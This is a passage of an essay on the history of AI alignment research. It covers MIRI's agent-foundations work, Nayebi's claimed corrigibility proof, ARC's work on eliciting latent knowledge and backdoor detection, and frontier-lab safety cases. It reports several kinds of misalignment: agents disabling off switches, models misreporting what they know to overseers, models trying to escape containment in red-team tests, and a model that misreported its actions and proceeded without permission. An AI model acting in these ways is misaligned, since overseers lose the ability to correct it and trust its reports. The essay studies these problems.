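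Suppose the market charged 15 cents for every claim like "this distant digit of pi is a 7". As far as anyone knows, about one in ten such claims is true, so a trader who sold these shares would make about 5 cents on each, on average. The trader could make unlimited profits by staking only a small part of their money each time. A logical inductor must therefore bring the price down to about 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better than chance. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists. In the long run, its probabilities obey the usual laws of probability, and it assigns high probability to theorems that follow a recognisable pattern well before their proofs arrive.

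Logical induction's guarantees all concern the long run. They set no useful limit on how long prices can stay wrong, and a trader can make a large profit from the market's mistakes as long as the total is finite. Logical induction is a good definition of reasonable belief about mathematics, much as Shannon's tree of moves defines good chess, but the algorithm is far too slow to use.

MIRI made less progress on the other HRAD problems. Logical inductors trust their own future beliefs to some extent, which helps with Vingean reflection, but this doesn't give a parent system a way to check a successor with a different design. In decision theory, MIRI's researchers proposed that an agent choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure, so that it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. But they had no general account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different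 output. Nobody found a practical way for an agent to model a world that contains the agent.

One of the more elegant results uses Löb's theorem to show that two programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so each choice depends on the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a claim that provably follows from its own provability is itself provable, so both programs do cooperate, even if their code differs.

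Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, counts this among the field's deep insights in *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on AI alignment. He concedes that nobody has yet built on them in a way that makes their depth obvious. A commenter whose earlier work supplied the main result about cooperation doubted that the field had much connection with the AI systems people are building now, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

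### MIRI's change of strategy

In 2017 MIRI explained how such research could affect the outcome. It hoped that a careful project with a lead over its rivals would build the least capable aligned AGI that could end the immediate danger from other AGI projects. The developers would know how their system broke problems down and what each part was working on. They would state and check every basic assumption behind their argument that it was safe, and make only changes that kept it understandable. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI could not meet this standard without years of extra work, so it wanted to steer researchers towards kinds that could.

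In 2018 MIRI announced new lines of research, most of which it planned to keep private. One sought new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent. At the end of 2020 MIRI said this push had largely failed, because Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it the organisation's main effort.

A MIRI staff member later explained that the leadership still thought the research was producing results, but too slowly for the time they believed was left. Some researchers continued with the older programs. MIRI wanted hundreds of other people to try different approaches. It preferred long shots that would really help if they succeeded over safer projects that would help little.

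In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and said it had grown more pessimistic that technical work would succeed unless policy gave the field more time. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year to continue their work elsewhere. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares stated their view even more plainly in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI did not produce a usable design, and it doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment in time at the present pace. Its failure to finish the theory is not evidence that developers don't need one.

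### A claimed proof of corrigibility

Another aim of the 2014 agenda was to build agents that cooperate while their programmers fix mistakes. In 2015 Soares and three colleagues turned this into a list of requirements: the agent should shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not press it itself, ensure that any agents it creates behave the same way, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They did not find a design that met them all. Nayebi claims to have one in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025).

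He uses a game in which an assistant has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan at once, which disables the off switch, or turn itself off, or wait for a human to approve the plan or shut it down. The assistant maximises

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

- U₁ is 1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it acts or turns itself off.
- U₂ penalises any change in whether the off switch works.
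- U₃ is 1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ penalises effects that would be hard to reverse, on a scale from −1 to 0.
- U₅ measures usefulness, between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ must be positive and decreasing, with large enough gaps between them:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅,

where |c| is the size of the smallest nonzero penalty U₄ can give. Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and only then tries to be useful.

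If B and |c| are both 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. An assistant that waits but lies, has the worst possible side effects and does its task as badly as possible scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. One that acts without permission but does everything else perfectly scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting is still better.

The assistant defers because deferring scores higher under its goal than any other action could. This design is reasonable, but the hard part becomes building a system that actually has that goal. One commenter worried that an agent with strict priorities would never get past its first priority, because it could always make success slightly more certain. Nayebi answered that the four safety terms are checks on the current step, and that waiting satisfies the first term completely. The commenter agreed that this worked in theory, but thought it would be hard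 to get a real AI that was short-sighted about exactly those four terms.

### Average error and the theorem

A real system would have to learn U from data and would make mistakes. In the abstract, Nayebi says the probability of a violation stays bounded even if the system learns each term only to within a small mean-squared error, which is an average. The theorems assume something much stronger. If Û is the learned version of U, they require

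|Û(h) − U(h)| ≤ ε_model for every history h,

where a history records everything that happened in the game. The probability of a violation in one round is then at most C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). Here ε_ctrl measures how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one on average, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is about 2.3, so if both errors are 0.001 the probability is at most about 1.2%.

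Suppose Û is exactly right except on one history in a million, where it is too high by 10. The mean-squared error is 0.0001, but ε_model is 10, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. An assistant that searches for high scores would also have a reason to bring about that one history. The condition on Û is therefore a worst-case condition, although ε_ctrl, the policy's shortfall in expected utility, is an average. The condition on Û would be hard to meet, because training reduces average error and the proof requires accuracy on every history. If a developer could establish that accuracy, the result would be a tail-probability guarantee.

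Nayebi's definition of ε_ctrl also makes a strong assumption, that the policy is nearly the best one according to the true U and not merely according to Û. With the weights above, each failure to wait lowers U by at least 1, so a policy within 0.001 of the best can fail to wait at most 0.1% of the time, regardless of how well the system learned U. The theorem therefore helps little with the case that worried MIRI and Christiano, a system that is very good at pursuing a slightly wrong goal.

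Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, and to assistants that create other agents, which he assumes inherit the same U. Later rewards could then outweigh the penalty for misbehaving in the current round, so the assistant has to discount the future heavily. If |c| is 1, a reward in the next round must count less than a third as much as one now, unless the designers limit the size of rewards in some other way. The bound also weakens quickly as rounds are added. With a discount factor of 0.3, the errors are multiplied by 1 for one round, but by about 73,000 for ten rounds (the sum of (1/0.3)ᵗ from t = 0 to 9). The true risk may be much smaller than the bound, but a guarantee for an agent that works for days would require extremely small errors.

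Nayebi shows that no algorithm can always determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever misbehave, using an argument like the one behind Rice's theorem. He claims that a fast randomised check can decide whether the chance of misbehaviour within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. As stated, this seems too strong, because an agent could guess a random answer to a logic puzzle and misbehave only if the answer was right. A fast check would then also reveal whether any such puzzle has a solution. Checking that misbehaviour isn't common is a more realistic aim.

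His related work on the difficulty of alignment treats it as a problem of communication. N agents, including people and AI systems, exchange messages until they roughly agree on M objectives. Even if they all reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power, the hardest cases require a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M · N² · log(1/ε),

where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate. Going from 5 objectives to 5,000 multiplies this minimum by 1,000. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, the cost can grow exponentially with the number of situations they have to distinguish, if rare events matter. Nayebi concludes that developers should aim for a small set of values such as corrigibility, and concentrate their testing on the situations most important for safety.

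A commenter objected that a language model may already have learned most of what there is to know about human values from its training text, so developers need only point to it. Nayebi replied that somebody still has to supply the information, whether before or after that stage of training. The commenter answered that some bits are much easier to supply than others, and that trillions of words of text supply a great many. This seems right as a point about how easy the information is to supply. The lower bound also describes the hardest cases, and nobody knows whether human values are among them.

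### From never failing to rarely failing

Christiano's work also moved away from what he first asked for. None of his three techniques from 2018 has produced a frontier model that never fails malignly, and nobody has shown that this is impossible.

After founding ARC in 2021, Christiano concentrated on cases where an AI knows more than its overseer about what is happening off camera. ARC called the problem of getting the AI to report this knowledge *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose developers train a part of the AI to answer questions, using situations that people can check. That part might learn to translate what the AI knows into words, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the same answers in training and differ only when the cameras are misleading, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. For each training method it considered,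 ARC could describe circumstances in which the AI would learn to predict the person's beliefs instead of reporting what it knows.

ARC next looked for a way round the problem. Developers would explain why a model behaves as it does in ordinary use, then flag any new output that explanation didn't cover. They would only have to notice when an output had an unusual cause, not understand the model's reasoning. The work on detecting backdoors came from this plan.

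ARC has since turned to estimating the probability of rare failures. It still wants methods that work whatever a neural network contains, in keeping with Christiano's pessimistic 2021 methodology. But its aim for the finished model is now a very low probability of catastrophe, whereas in 2018 the aim was that catastrophe never happen. The program is still under way, but its proofs are mainly for random networks, and Christiano estimates that it is unlikely to reach its most ambitious goals in time.

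### Whether events have vindicated either side

Christiano was right about how people would build powerful AI. Ngo agrees that developers have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he points out that prosaic AI was both a prediction and a research strategy, and that the prediction's success doesn't show that the strategy makes systems safe. One commenter thought events had "resoundingly vindicated" Christiano's outlook and that technical safety had become surprisingly good. Ngo found the claim about safety bizarre after the hacking incidents of 2026. The commenter replied that those incidents revealed a problem, and that she was not claiming AI systems were already safe.

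Ngo thinks most alignment researchers have stopped looking for deep scientific explanations and now improve existing systems step by step. He considers agent foundations, the field that grew out of HRAD, the only part of alignment research that consistently aims higher. A senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him that the best way to follow the company's progress was to use Claude and see how aligned it was, which is an average-case test.

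In a second essay, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo also argues that the practical approach sped up the technology it was meant to make safe, because it helped the three leading AI companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. If so, some of Christiano's side made MIRI's goal harder to reach by leaving less time for theory.

Several commenters doubted that more theory would have helped. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo answered that physics also looked too complicated before Newton, and biology before Darwin, though he conceded that some fields have stayed messy. His examples are all successes, so they don't show how often searches for such theories succeed. Others warned that a good theory of intelligence could itself make AI more capable. Ngo's best reply is that MIRI planned to understand agency before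 building anything, so it had not built a dangerous system when the research stalled.

### What developers ask for in 2026

Developers have borrowed another standard, the safety case, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Neither definition requires that the system never fail. The context matters because a safety case for a model on an isolated computer provides little evidence that the same model is safe with internet access.

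In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four ways a developer can argue that a catastrophe is unlikely. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause one, that outside controls would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. An argument from inability comes closest to a worst-case guarantee, since it covers whatever the model might try, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. An argument from trustworthiness needs the kind of evidence that MIRI and Christiano were looking for.

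In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The decision would then come before release, which makes sense after a summer in which agents did harm during tests. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, did not know whether the measures would be enough, but thought that carrying them out fully would be a huge improvement.

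In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged that the risk of its models' misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. OpenAI's guidelines describe the work a developer should do before making such a judgement. Both approaches concern the tail probability of a catastrophe, but "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. A complete tail-probability guarantee would specify the probability, the distribution of situations, and what counts as a catastrophe.

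Some release decisions rest on simpler measurements. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Such a comparison is an average-case measure, since it depends on how often a model misbehaves in a set of tests. It was enough to stop this release, but a better score would not have ruled out a rare catastrophic failure.

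OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment system. If this adversarial search fails, it shows only that those models did not find a way out. OpenAI also uses several layers of protection in case one fails, but they reduce the risk less if the same skill would defeat more than one of them.

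OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company's argument depends more on alignment as a model gains wider access, which is also when a rare malign failure could do the most damage and containment protects least against it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still sets its basic rules for the most serious risks, as OpenAI (2026) explained in May when it described how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Other companies have their own rules, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. That body could ask every developer to state what probability of catastrophe it considers acceptable, and over what range of situations.
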